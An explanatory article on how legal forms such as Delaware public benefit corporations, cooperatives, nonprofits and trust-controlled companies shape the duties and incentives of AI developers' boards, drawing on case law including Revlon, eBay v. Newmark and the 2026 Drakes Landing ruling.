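# Benefit corporations, cooperatives and other alternative corporate structures for organisations building AI

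## What a company's legal form decides

The legal form of a business is the set of rules it takes on when its founders register it. Most large businesses are conventional for-profit companies, which directors run for the benefit of shareholders. The alternatives include the benefit corporation, the community interest company (CIC), the cooperative, the nonprofit, and the company whose directors a trust appoints. Some organisations that build artificial intelligence have adopted one or more of these forms so that they don't make every decision for profit. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs its business through a public benefit corporation (PBC), Delaware's version of the benefit corporation, and a nonprofit foundation controls the PBC. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a PBC, and a trust can elect directors to its board. Among much smaller organisations, READ-COOP, whose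 software transcribes historical handwriting, is a cooperative, and CommonAI is a British CIC.

Each alternative differs from the conventional company in specific ways, so the conventional form needs explaining first. Delaware's version matters most for AI because the OpenAI and Anthropic companies are both Delaware corporations. Company law in the United States is state law, and a business can register in a state where it has no office.

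### Shares, directors and the charter

A Delaware company begins when someone files a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, the charter must give the company's name, its registered office, the shares it may issue and its purpose. The stated purpose can simply be to engage in any lawful activity. Founders may add other terms, such as limits on the powers of directors or shareholders, or a requirement that certain decisions receive a larger vote than the statute demands.

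A share usually carries one vote and a claim on whatever the company pays out, so someone with a tenth of the shares has a tenth of the votes and receives a tenth of any dividend. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* lets a company separate voting power from dividend rights. The company can create classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers, and preferred classes that collect dividends before the rest. Founders of technology companies have often used classes with unequal voting rights to keep control after selling most of the equity.

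The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* gives management of a company to a board of directors, who need not own any shares. Shareholders have power over who sits on the board. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without cause. A charter can weaken this power by staggering the directors' terms over two or three years. Shareholders can then remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

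The board also decides whether to pay dividends. Shareholders have no right to them, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 170*, and directors may pay them only out of surplus or net profits. A shareholder who dislikes the decision can vote for different directors or sell their shares. If the company closes, shareholders receive what remains after it has paid its creditors.

### Fiduciary duty and the business judgment rule

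Fiduciary duty is directors' legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those the law says they serve. In a conventional company, those are the corporation and its stockholders (shareholders). The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains both duties. The duty of care requires directors to make informed decisions by critically reviewing the material information, but courts intervene only for gross negligence. A company's charter may exempt directors from paying damages for breaching this duty. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and in the company's interest rather than their own, and no charter can remove liability for breaching it. Loyalty also forbids directors to have the company break the law to make a profit.

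Miller (2023) finds that courts gave stockholders priority as early as 1855, in a US Supreme Court decision, and later in English cases of 1864 and 1876 that allowed directors to consider customers or employees only as a means of benefiting stockholders. How much this priority constrains a board depends on how closely judges review the board's decisions, and the review is usually light.

The reason is the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors made a decision on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. A stockholder who challenges the decision must bring some evidence to the contrary, such as evidence of self-dealing, as Open Casebook's *Aronson v. Lewis* explains. Otherwise the court leaves the decision alone, even if it turned out badly. So a conventional board can raise wages or give to charity if there is some rational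 account of how stockholders eventually gain. By the same reasoning, it can hold back a product for more safety testing.

Directors lose this protection when most of them have a personal interest in the decision. They may then have to prove that the deal was entirely fair to the company. Delaware relaxed its rules on such conflicts in 2025. Under the current Delaware Code, most deals between a company and its controlling stockholder are safe from challenge if either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders approves them with full information.

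*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) shows how these standards work and where a conventional board's freedom ends. In 2008 Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, the founder and the chief executive of the classified-advertising site craigslist, together owned more than 70% of the company and ran it largely as a free public service. The auction company eBay owned 28.4% and had begun to compete with craigslist. Acting as directors, Newmark and Buckmaster took three measures against eBay, and a Delaware court judged each by a different standard.

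Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who controlled craigslist, staggered the directors' terms, which made it harder for eBay to elect anyone to the board. The judge applied the business judgment rule and let this stand.

They also issued new shares to themselves, on terms that eBay declined, and so deliberately cut eBay's holding to 24.9%, just too little to guarantee it a board seat. Craigslist had three board seats and cumulative voting, which lets a holder give all its votes to one candidate. A holder with a fraction *s* of the shares can give one candidate 3*s* votes. The other holders have 3(1 − *s*) votes to spread over three candidates, or 1 − *s* each. The minority is sure of a seat only if 3*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, that is, if *s* is greater than one quarter. Because the two men were on both sides of the share issue, they had to show that it was entirely fair. They could not, and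 the judge cancelled it.

Finally they adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute the holding of anyone who bought a large block of shares. They said it would preserve the site's public-service culture after their deaths. The judge required them to show that the threat was real and that the plan was a reasonable response to it. He wrote that he admired their wish to serve communities, but he struck the plan down because directors of a for-profit company could not use it to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization".

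The ruling's scope is debatable. It concerned a defensive device aimed at a minority investor, and the judge observed that the pair could preserve the company's culture for as long as they held a majority. He added that nobody would have had reason to object if they had been the only stockholders affected. The controllers of a conventional company can therefore go a long way in pursuing a purpose they share. But the two men could not bind their successors, and much of the interest in other legal forms comes from wanting to do so.

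### The Revlon duty

A board loses most of its latitude when control of the company is for sale. In 1985 Pantry Pride, a supermarket chain, tried to buy the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon's board thought the offer of $45 a share grossly inadequate and took steps to block it. Pantry Pride then raised its bid to $50 and later to $53, and the board authorised talks with other buyers. In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986), the Supreme Court of Delaware approved the early defences but held that once the board authorised those talks, the company was for sale and the directors had become "auctioneers" whose job was to get stockholders the best price.

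Revlon's directors instead agreed to sell to an investment firm, Forstmann Little, at $57.25 a share, against Pantry Pride's $56.25, and gave it a lock-up, an option that in effect ended the bidding. One aim was to support the value of notes that Revlon had issued, whose holders were threatening to sue. The court held that the noteholders already had their rights by contract and that the directors owed them nothing further. It also found that the extra dollar was worth less than it seemed because of the time value of money. The directors themselves benefited most from the deal, because they avoided a lawsuit.

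The Revlon duty requires the board of a conventional company that is selling control to take reasonable steps to get stockholders the best price available. Courts also examine the sale more closely than they would under the business judgment rule. The Revlon duty is not a new type of fiduciary duty, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) points out in its guide for directors, and it does not oblige a board to put the company up for sale. Miller finds the same distinction in an English railway case of 1883, in which the court allowed directors to be generous to others while the business was running but not once they were winding it up.

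A company's mission is most at risk when its owner changes, which is also when a conventional board has the least freedom to accept a lower price from a buyer it trusts more. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 ruling that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), by contrast, need not seek only the best price.

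### Four questions for comparing forms

Four questions pick out what differs from one form to another:

1. What purpose must the directors serve?
2. Who chooses and removes them?
3. Who may receive the profits and assets?
4. How hard is the arrangement to change?

Who controls a company, who receives its profits and what purpose it serves are largely independent of one another. Directors of a benefit corporation must weigh a public benefit alongside shareholders' returns, but shareholders still elect the board and receive the profits. Members of a cooperative hold the votes, usually one each regardless of how much capital they contribute, and the cooperative may have no wider public purpose.

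A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to those who control it, a rule known as the non-distribution constraint. It can charge customers and pay its staff market salaries, but any surplus must go towards its purpose. The law professor Jens Dammann, in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, calls this constraint the key characteristic of a nonprofit and notes that a public benefit corporation has nothing like it. The constraint stops controllers from enriching themselves through dividends, but it also removes an investor's reason to buy in, which is a serious drawback for an organisation that needs billions of dollars of computing equipment.

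A nonprofit's legal form leaves much about voting rights open. Delaware nonprofits are commonly nonstock corporations, which have members instead of shareholders, and the Delaware Code allows those members to have full voting rights, limited voting rights or none.

How hard a company's purpose is to change matters as much as what the purpose is. In a conventional company, the board proposes a change to the charter and holders of a majority of the voting shares usually approve it, so a purpose clause lasts only until both groups want to change it. A mission lock is any legal device that makes a company's stated purpose hard for its owners or managers to change. Some locks are set by statute, such as the community interest company's (CIC's) asset lock, which members cannot vote away, while others exist only in a company's charter.

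| Form | Purpose directors must serve | Who chooses and removes directors | Who may receive profits and assets | How hard to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional company | Value for shareholders | Shareholders, usually by number of shares | Shareholders | Board and a majority of voting shares |
| Benefit corporation | Shareholders' returns weighed with a public benefit | Shareholders | Shareholders, without a cap | In Delaware, as for a conventional company; many other states require two thirds |
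| CIC | Benefit to a community | Members (shareholders, if it has shares) | Mainly the community; law caps dividends to private investors and locks the assets | Very hard: it cannot turn back into an ordinary company |
| Cooperative | Members' common needs | Members, usually one vote each | Members, often in proportion to their use of it | A members' vote; rules vary by country |
| Nonprofit | Its stated purpose | Its members or the existing board | Nobody who controls it | Hard for charities, whose assets stay bound to their purpose under public supervision |
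| Trust-controlled company | That of the underlying company | Trustees, for some or all seats | Shareholders of the underlying company | Depends on the trust's terms and the charter |

The entries give the usual position, and a well-drafted charter can move a company some way from its row.

### Forms, certificates and charter terms

A benefit corporation is a legal form. People often confuse it with a B Corp, which is any business that B Lab, a private nonprofit, has certified as meeting its social and environmental standards. A company with another legal form can also be certified, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*.

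The confusion arose because the American benefit corporation grew out of the certificate, unlike cooperatives and charities, which are centuries old, and Britain's CIC, introduced in 2005. Engadget reports that B Lab decided certification was not enough, had lawyers draft a model statute and lobbied state legislatures to pass it. Maryland passed it first, in 2010, and Delaware created the PBC in 2013. More than 40 states now offer some version. Nobody knows how many companies have adopted it. The Grunin Center could confirm close to 7,000 from public records in 13 jurisdictions, but Delaware, probably one of the main hubs, publishes no usable list.

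Trust control, the last row of the table, is an arrangement that a company writes into its own charter, usually by giving a special class of shares to a trust, so it is not a legal form either. OpenAI's structure also depends on a special class of shares. Its foundation held about 26% of the business when the current structure took effect in October 2025, but it appoints every director because it owns the Class N shares. The PBC statute does not give a foundation that power, and without the Class N shares the investors would elect the board.

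The Delaware Code lets any corporation, including a conventional one, reserve the election of directors to one class of shares in its charter. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. An AI developer's status as a public benefit corporation therefore determines what its directors must weigh, but who can dismiss them depends mostly on its charter and on how large a vote is needed to amend it.

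## Why legal form might affect how safely AI is built

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual structures in the hope of building AI more carefully than a conventional company would. Whether a structure can have that effect depends on five premises:

1. A developer bears only part of the harm its systems may cause.
2. Directors who answer to investors will therefore spend too little on safety.
3. Legal form can change what directors may do, what they must do, or whom they answer to.
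4. The change survives the company's need for capital, staff and business partners.
5. Rivals do not cancel out one developer's restraint.

Building AI carefully takes time and money. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, write that this care includes testing a system during development, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it.

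### A worked example

Suppose a developer could delay a new model to test it further (all figures here are invented). The delay would cost $1bn in profit and cut the chance that the model causes $500bn of harm from 1% to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected harm by 0.5% of $500bn, or $2.5bn. The developer would bear only 2% of any harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, so its own share of the saving would be $50m.

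| Board | Cost of delay | Avoided harm that the board counts | Net result of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | $1bn | $50m | −$950m | Release now |
| Counts harm to everyone in full | $1bn | $2.5bn | +$1.5bn | Delay |
| Counts harm to everyone in full, but rivals recreate 80% of the risk | $1bn | $500m | −$500m | Release now |

A board can choose the delay without counting other people's losses in full. Let *w* be the value it places on a dollar of harm to outsiders. In millions of dollars, it delays if 50 + 2,450*w* is greater than 1,000, so *w* must be above about 0.39. Benefit corporation law requires directors to weigh other interests but sets no figure for *w*, so two boards with the same duty could reach different decisions. If rivals would recreate some of the risk, a board that counts all harm in full should still delay as long as they would recreate less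 than 60% of it.

Stricter liability law might be an alternative to changing the board's duties. By the same arithmetic, a profit-maximising board would also delay if the law made the developer bear more than 40% of the harm.

The example is simpler than any real decision. It leaves out the loss to customers when a useful product arrives late, and the share of the developer's lost profit that goes to competitors. The board in the example also knows the probabilities, which no real board does.

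### How much of the harm a developer bears

Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products even if they care only about profit. Customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues argue that these incentives are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model for safety, and its developer may not be able to predict its failures. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. For example, if a court system buys biased software to assess defendants, the bias harms the defendants more than the court.

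Some harms are hard to attribute to any one company, such as when AI-generated material gradually makes people distrust what they read online. A catastrophe could cause more damage than the developer and its insurers could pay for. A company with $100bn of assets can lose no more than that, whether it causes $100bn of damage or $500bn, so it has too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes. Future generations may also suffer, and they cannot sue the developer or switch to a competitor.

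This is the best supported of the five premises, but the developer's share of the harm can vary. Accidents that injure paying customers cost the developer money. Few laws dealt specifically with AI when Askell and colleagues were writing, but the European Union has since adopted its AI Act, and rules of that kind make carelessness more expensive.

### What directors who answer to investors will do

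A developer that bears little of the harm it causes may still take care if its directors want to and the law lets them. Evidence from large public companies suggests that directors seldom give much weight to interests other than shareholders'. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, announced that its members would run their companies for the benefit of employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) found in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* that most of the chief executives had signed without seeking their boards' approval, before or afterwards, which suggests that they did not expect the statement to change much. Many of the companies revised their governance guidelines over the next year, but most of the guidelines still put shareholders first.

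Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that corporate leaders have strong incentives not to protect other groups beyond what serves shareholders. The incentives they examine include pay, the executive job market and the threat of takeover. Their conclusion supports the premise, but it also raises a problem for benefit corporations. A new purpose clause permits directors to consider the public without changing their pay or career prospects, so it will achieve little by itself if incentives explain how directors behave.

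Others object that conventional boards are free to be careful, because the business judgment rule protects decisions with a plausible benefit to stockholders. Weiss (2026) argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that safety spending usually has such a benefit, since accidents bring lawsuits, bad publicity and tighter regulation. Founders can also ask investors to agree in advance not to sue over particular matters. Venture capital investors, who buy stakes in young companies, rarely sue founders, because a reputation for doing so would put off other founders.

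Weiss's objection is convincing for ordinary safety work but weaker for a precaution as expensive as the one in the example. The delay saves the developer $50m and costs it $1bn, and no honest forecast of lawsuits and publicity would make up the difference. Directors could approve it only by deliberately giving up shareholders' money to benefit others, and Weiss acknowledges that a promise not to sue does not protect directors who do that. A conventional board might get away with it by keeping quiet about its reasons, but the directors of craigslist stated theirs openly and lost their poison pill. The premise therefore holds best for large precautions with no plausible business case.

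### What a different form can change

The most certain effect of a benefit corporation's legal duties is that directors may sacrifice profit, which matters most for large precautions. Their duty to consider the public adds less than it seems to, because courts review how directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) balance competing interests about as lightly as they review any other business decision. Weiss concludes that founders could get most of what a PBC offers by writing terms into a conventional company's charter, such as a shareholder veto over decisions that affect safety.

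Making directors answer to someone other than investors could have a larger effect, because it changes the directors' incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given power to a mission guardian, a person or body that investors do not choose and that can put the mission ahead of investors' wishes. A guardian that owns no shares and that investors cannot dismiss has less reason to release a dangerous product.

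Bad decisions can come from ignorance as well as from conflicts of interest. Weiss points out that outside directors usually know less about a technology than the people who built it. They may approve something dangerous, or distrust the founders' motives and block something safe. How much this matters depends on the product. Judging whether an AI system that controls nuclear missiles might escape human control takes technical skill, though the consequences of an escape would be obvious to anyone. A music recommender is easy to understand, but judging whether it reinforces cultural prejudice takes knowledge of society, which an outsider may well have. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* adds that the guardians of a company's mission may harm both investors and the mission.

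A company can also limit what its investors may earn, as OpenAI began to do in 2019. Weiss uses a hypothetical example to show how a cap can discourage investors from supporting safety measures. Two investors each own half of a company worth $100m. A safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120m, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90m, because of the feature's cost. An investor without a cap gains $2.5m on average and supports the feature. An investor whose payout is capped at $50m gains nothing if the value rises and loses $5m if it falls. That is an average loss of $2.5m, which gives the investor a financial reason to oppose the feature. A cap far above any likely payout would not affect investors' incentives.

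The problem arises with precautions that raise the company's expected value. If a precaution lowers it, as the $1bn delay does, a cap well below the likely payout does weaken investors' objections, because they would receive the same amount either way.

### Why founders would tie their own hands

Founders who accept such limits give up money or power, and economic theory offers several reasons why they might. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the law professor Henry Hansmann argued that buyers sometimes cannot tell whether they received what they paid for, a problem he called contract failure. Someone who gives to a famine charity does not see the food arrive, and the family of a nursing-home resident sees little of the daily care. A for-profit supplier can cut quality and keep the savings. A nonprofit has less reason to do so because the non-distribution constraint bars its controllers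 from taking the surplus, so buyers have more reason to trust it.

In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001), the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer modelled why a founder might choose nonprofit status. The founder of a nonprofit can still take some of the surplus as perks, such as pleasant offices or lighter work, but values these less than cash. This weakens the temptation to cut quality, and customers who understand this will pay more. Even a completely selfish founder may therefore choose to run a nonprofit. In a simplified case where a dollar of perks is worth 80 cents to the founder, nonprofit status leaves the founder better off if it raises the surplus by more than a quarter.

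In *Profit with Purpose?* (2017), the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak present a theory of businesses that pursue a social goal alongside profit. Such a business leaves its managers free to choose between profit and purpose as circumstances change. In their theory, this freedom is useful only if the managers care about the purpose, so choosing managers who do matters a great deal. Much the same applies to a benefit corporation, because its directors have wide discretion over how to balance the two.

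Buyers of AI cannot easily check a model's safety, which is the kind of contract failure Hansmann described. But contract failure concerns a company and the people who deal with it, and much of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders, who pay nothing and so cannot reward a developer for being trustworthy. A founder gains from making a commitment to outsiders only if customers, staff, donors or regulators care about what happens to them. This also gives founders a reason to appear committed without being so. Weiss suggests in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute, that these structures may work better as public relations than as a way to enforce a commitment.

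### Capital, staff and partners

Companies can abandon even sincere social commitments. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called the tendency of public companies to do this "amoral drift" and explained it through takeovers. A bidder offers a high price for a "clean" company, planning to make it more profitable by making it "dirty". A small shareholder may dislike the plan but accepts the money, knowing that their shares will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and make the company dirty themselves. Hart and Zingales suggested taking power away from shareholders, for instance through shares with unequal votes or a board like that of a charitable foundation.

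*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that they prepared for the wrong threat. Both were private companies at the time, without many small shareholders. The chapter argues that the danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who have a large stake in future profits and are hard to replace. Workers who depend on a salary tend to want a stable employer, but engineers who own shares gain from risky growth and can quickly find another job if it goes wrong. An employee share sale in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $80bn, up from $29bn the year before. Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power.

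The chapter's main evidence is the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days, after staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The chapter describes its explanation of these events as speculative. Employees may have been protecting the value of their shares, or they may have thought the board was wrong.

Weiss attributes investor pressure to bargaining power. Venture capital investors provide money in stages, so a company running out of cash has to listen to them. Large technology companies often invest for reasons other than financial returns, such as early access to a startup's technology. Deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups in 2023, and in a survey of 79 corporate venture capital units, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.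 A cap on profits does little to restrain such investors. Founders also have leverage, because the company may be worth little without them.

Even a perfectly public-spirited guardian might give in to an investor's threat. Weiss imagines a product worth 5 units to society without an extra safety feature and 15 with it. An investor threatens to withdraw, which would close the company, unless the company releases the product immediately. The guardian releases it without the feature, since 5 is better than nothing, and society loses the other 10. If the product would instead do a net harm of 5 without the feature and a net good of 5 with it, the guardian lets the company close, and society loses the 5 it could have had. Only a guardian who never compromised could ignore the threat, and such a guardian would block useful products too.

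The threat may be weaker than Weiss's example implies. An investor who closes a company destroys the value of their own shares, and a developer with several sources of money and computing power can turn to another.

Unusual structures can also make it harder to raise money and hire staff. Investors who have no say over a sale of the company may offer less for its shares. Founders may put in less effort if a guardian can replace them over a debatable safety question, and good engineers may prefer an employer that does not cap their gains. Weiss thinks that a few celebrated startups can overcome these disadvantages but that the typical startup cannot. Fame does not protect a startup indefinitely, however. OpenAI's investors gained bargaining power as its need for capital grew.

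*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers ways to pay staff without turning them into superstakeholders. A company could give staff more shares if it meets safety targets. But safety is hard to measure, whoever measures it gains power over everyone's pay, and a three-year award does little to discourage risks that may take decades to appear. Alternatively, the company could pay staff in cash and raise the money through special debt. Lenders might forgive the debt if the company meets social goals, or accept low interest on debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. Finding enough willing lenders would be difficult because AI development is so expensive.

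### Whether rivals cancel out restraint

Even a developer that keeps its commitments faces pressure from competitors. Askell and colleagues describe how this could lead to a race to the bottom. If the first company to release a system gains the most, a company can get ahead by cutting its safety work, and the others then cut theirs to keep up. They end up in much the same positions as before, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to do better by being less careful itself.

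Rivals may recreate the risks that a more cautious company avoids, and how much they do so depends partly on the advantage of being first. Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios and note that latecomers sometimes do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market. They also ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe products expensive for every drug company.

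They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- developers trust one another;
- they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a company loses little if others fail to match its restraint;
- a company gains little by cheating;
- they all lose a lot if everyone cheats.

Legal form could plausibly make a company's promises more believable by preventing investors from overturning them. It could also protect directors from dismissal if competitors do not show the same restraint, but it would not reduce the gains from cheating. Rivals need not always have a negative effect. If the delay in the example persuaded them to slow down too, it could avoid more than $2.5bn of expected harm.

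*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition for profit is at odds with safety and proposes converting the core AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies under collective ownership. It cites research suggesting that democratically owned and not-for-profit businesses are more likely than shareholder-owned companies to meet people's real needs and respond to environmental problems. That research is about businesses in general and may not apply to AI developers, which need far more capital than most.

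Superstakeholders are a particular problem for worker ownership. Employees with votes and a share of the profits could have the same financial reasons to favour growth as employees with stock, and people outside the company would have no vote. Because AI affects everyone and not just the staff of a few companies, O'Neill and colleagues also see a strong case for nationalising AI development or moving it to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

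Bebchuk and Tallarita prefer laws, regulations and taxes to relying on directors' goodwill. They warn that faith in voluntary protection can delay such measures by making them seem unnecessary. A company can adopt a careful structure and also support regulation, but only regulation can bind its rivals.

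## Benefit corporations

A benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public benefit alongside shareholders' returns, can list on a stock exchange like any other company. Before Anthropic's listing, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the company's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion would make it the world's most highly valued public benefit corporation (PBC).

The public benefit corporation (PBC) statute protects a board that delays a dangerous AI model at its investors' expense, but it does much less to stop a board from releasing the model despite the danger to the public.

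### What Delaware's statute requires

The statute consists of eight short sections, 361 to 368, of Delaware's General Corporation Law. Section 361 makes a PBC subject to ordinary company law except where the other sections set a different rule.

Section 362 requires the charter to identify one or more specific public benefits for the company to promote. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders as such. The effect may be charitable, educational, scientific or technological, among other things. This definition is broad enough to cover most businesses. The eyewear maker Warby Parker, a listed PBC, promotes access to products that help people's sight, according to CNA. An AI developer's public benefit could be making a risky technology less dangerous.

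Section 363 forbids a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a PBC, but a charity of that kind can own shares in one, as OpenAI's foundation does.

The central duty is in section 365(a). Directors must manage the company in a way that balances three things:

- the financial interests of the stockholders;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the charter.

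The statute does not rank these interests or set a minimum weight for any of them. The people materially affected by an AI developer might include customers, workers whose jobs change and victims of misuse, so the second interest could cover a large part of the population.

Section 365(b) limits the duty in two ways. First, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by an AI system may have a claim under other laws, but cannot sue the directors for balancing interests badly. Second, under a safe harbour, a director satisfies the duties owed to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The Delaware lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp.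 Fiduciary Duties*, describe this as a business judgment rule written into statute.

Under Section 365(c), a director's ownership of the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest, unless it would do so at a conventional company. This matters in AI because founders and directors may hold shares worth billions. A director whose wealth depends on an early release can still count as disinterested when weighing that release against public safety.

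The same section makes damages unlikely. A charter can exempt directors from damages unless they acted in bad faith or disloyally. Under section 365(c), failing to balance the three interests counts as neither by default, provided there is no conflict of interest. Founders who want a stricter duty can change that default when they write the charter.

Section 366 requires a statement to stockholders at least every two years. It must set out the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of those affected, the standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and standards and assesses its own results. The statute does not require publication or an outside audit, although a charter can require both. OpenAI's restructuring agreements go further and require an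 annual public report on its progress towards its mission, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has criticised the restructuring. In September 2026 the group expected the first report soon.

Section 367 allows only stockholders with a minimum holding to sue over the balancing duty.

A company usually adopts or drops PBC status by amending its charter. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote, and stockholders who objected to a conventional company becoming a PBC could have their shares appraised and take the value in cash. Delaware abolished the two-thirds requirement and this special appraisal right in 2020 (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, 2026). The ordinary rule for charter amendments now applies, so the change needs the board's approval and a majority of the voting shares.

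Suppose a founder with 40% of the votes wants to keep PBC status and all the other shareholders want to drop it. Under the old rule, the founder could block them. Today, they could drop it if the board agreed. The reform made it easier for companies to become PBCs, but it also weakened the status as a mission lock. A company can restore the higher threshold in its charter.

### Permission and compulsion

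In the earlier example, a developer's $1bn delay would mostly benefit outsiders. We assume here that the developer could legally delay or proceed, and that the directors making the decision are well informed and have no conflict of interest.

| Decision | Conventional company | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, openly putting the public ahead of stockholders | Open to challenge, because directors may help others only as a means of benefiting stockholders | Safe harbour protects it |
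| Release now | Business judgment rule protects it | Safe harbour protects it |

The PBC form changes the first row but barely changes the second. Reasonable people could approve either decision, so both meet the last condition of the safe harbour. A board that cares about safety gains a freedom it lacked, while one that cares only about growth can still release the model if it has informed itself and considered the three interests.

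Section 365(a) is nonetheless worded as a command, and it can still affect how boards act. Some directors will obey a legal duty even when nobody is likely to enforce it. Lawyers also have a reason to make boards follow it. Greco and Guarnera advise directors to inform themselves about all three interests and to record in the minutes that they considered each one. At an AI developer, following that advice would put the risk to the public on the board's agenda before a major decision, such as a release. A director worried about the release could then insist on a discussion.

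A board that ignored the public's interests entirely would be in a weaker legal position, because a court might find that its decision was not informed. The law's requirements are therefore mostly procedural, since directors have to consider the public's interests but may still put the stockholders' first.

### *Drakes Landing*: the first ruling on a change of control

For 13 years after Delaware created the PBC, no court issued a written decision on what a PBC's directors owe stockholders when control of the company changes hands. The first came on 29 July 2026 and concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students attending university in the United States.

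MPower's agreements with its lenders required it to have at least $17m in cash by 31 January 2025. It had tried and failed to raise equity. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109m of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock. The day before the deadline, they offered $20m of new financing on condition that they could convert that debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price later raised to $2.25. MPower had sold shares at $15.50 in 2021. Full conversion would raise the two firms' stake to about 85%, leaving other shareholders with about 15%.

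MPower's board provisionally accepted the terms and appointed a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to look for a similar sum on terms that would dilute the other stockholders less. A group of existing stockholders offered $20m, but the adviser rejected their offer. Holders of more than half the stock objected to the lenders' deal and asked for a vote, which MPower's chief executive and a company lawyer had also recommended. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a stockholder vote, and the firms gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto mergers, new debt and changes to the charter.

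Stockholders with nearly 30% of the common stock sued, arguing that the directors had breached the Revlon duty to seek the best price. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) dismissed the case in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*

The reasoning depends on a distinction between a standard of conduct, which sets out what directors should do, and a standard of review, which courts use to decide whether they did it. Delaware's courts have described Revlon as both. As a standard of conduct, Revlon requires directors to pursue only the best price, while Section 365(a) requires PBC directors to balance three interests. PBC directors cannot do both, so Cook held that the Revlon standard of conduct does not apply to a PBC.

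As a standard of review, Revlon means enhanced scrutiny, in which a court asks whether the directors acted reasonably. Cook left open whether some version of this still applies to benefit corporations, but thought it might, because people selling a company face the same temptations whether or not it has a public purpose. Under this version, which Cook called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, a court might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonable choices.

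The court did not need to answer the question because the safe harbour in section 365(b) was enough to decide the case. The stockholders conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they could not show gross negligence, the usual test of whether directors were properly informed. Even under the stricter test of reasonableness, they complained only that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal. That complaint concerned their own financial interest, and they alleged nothing about how the committee informed itself on the other two interests. Finally, a sensible person could have approved the deal, since MPower received money that it urgently needed.

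The claim that Tilden Park and King Street had helped the directors breach their duties also failed, because under section 365(b) the directors had satisfied those duties.

The ruling gives an AI developer's board valuable freedom in choosing a buyer. If the higher of two bids came from a buyer with a poor safety record, a conventional board would still have to favour it. A PBC's board can accept the lower bid if it has informed itself and has no conflict of interest, but the ruling does not oblige it to.

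International students, whom MPower exists to serve, played almost no part in the case. Keeping MPower in business may well have helped them, but Cook did not have to decide that. The stockholders argued late in the case that the committee had not balanced anything at all. Cook rejected this because their complaint had not alleged it and they offered no specific facts. They could have demanded the company's internal records before suing but did not. The dispute was about money, and the first people to benefit from the PBC's special protection in a change of control were three directors and two lenders.

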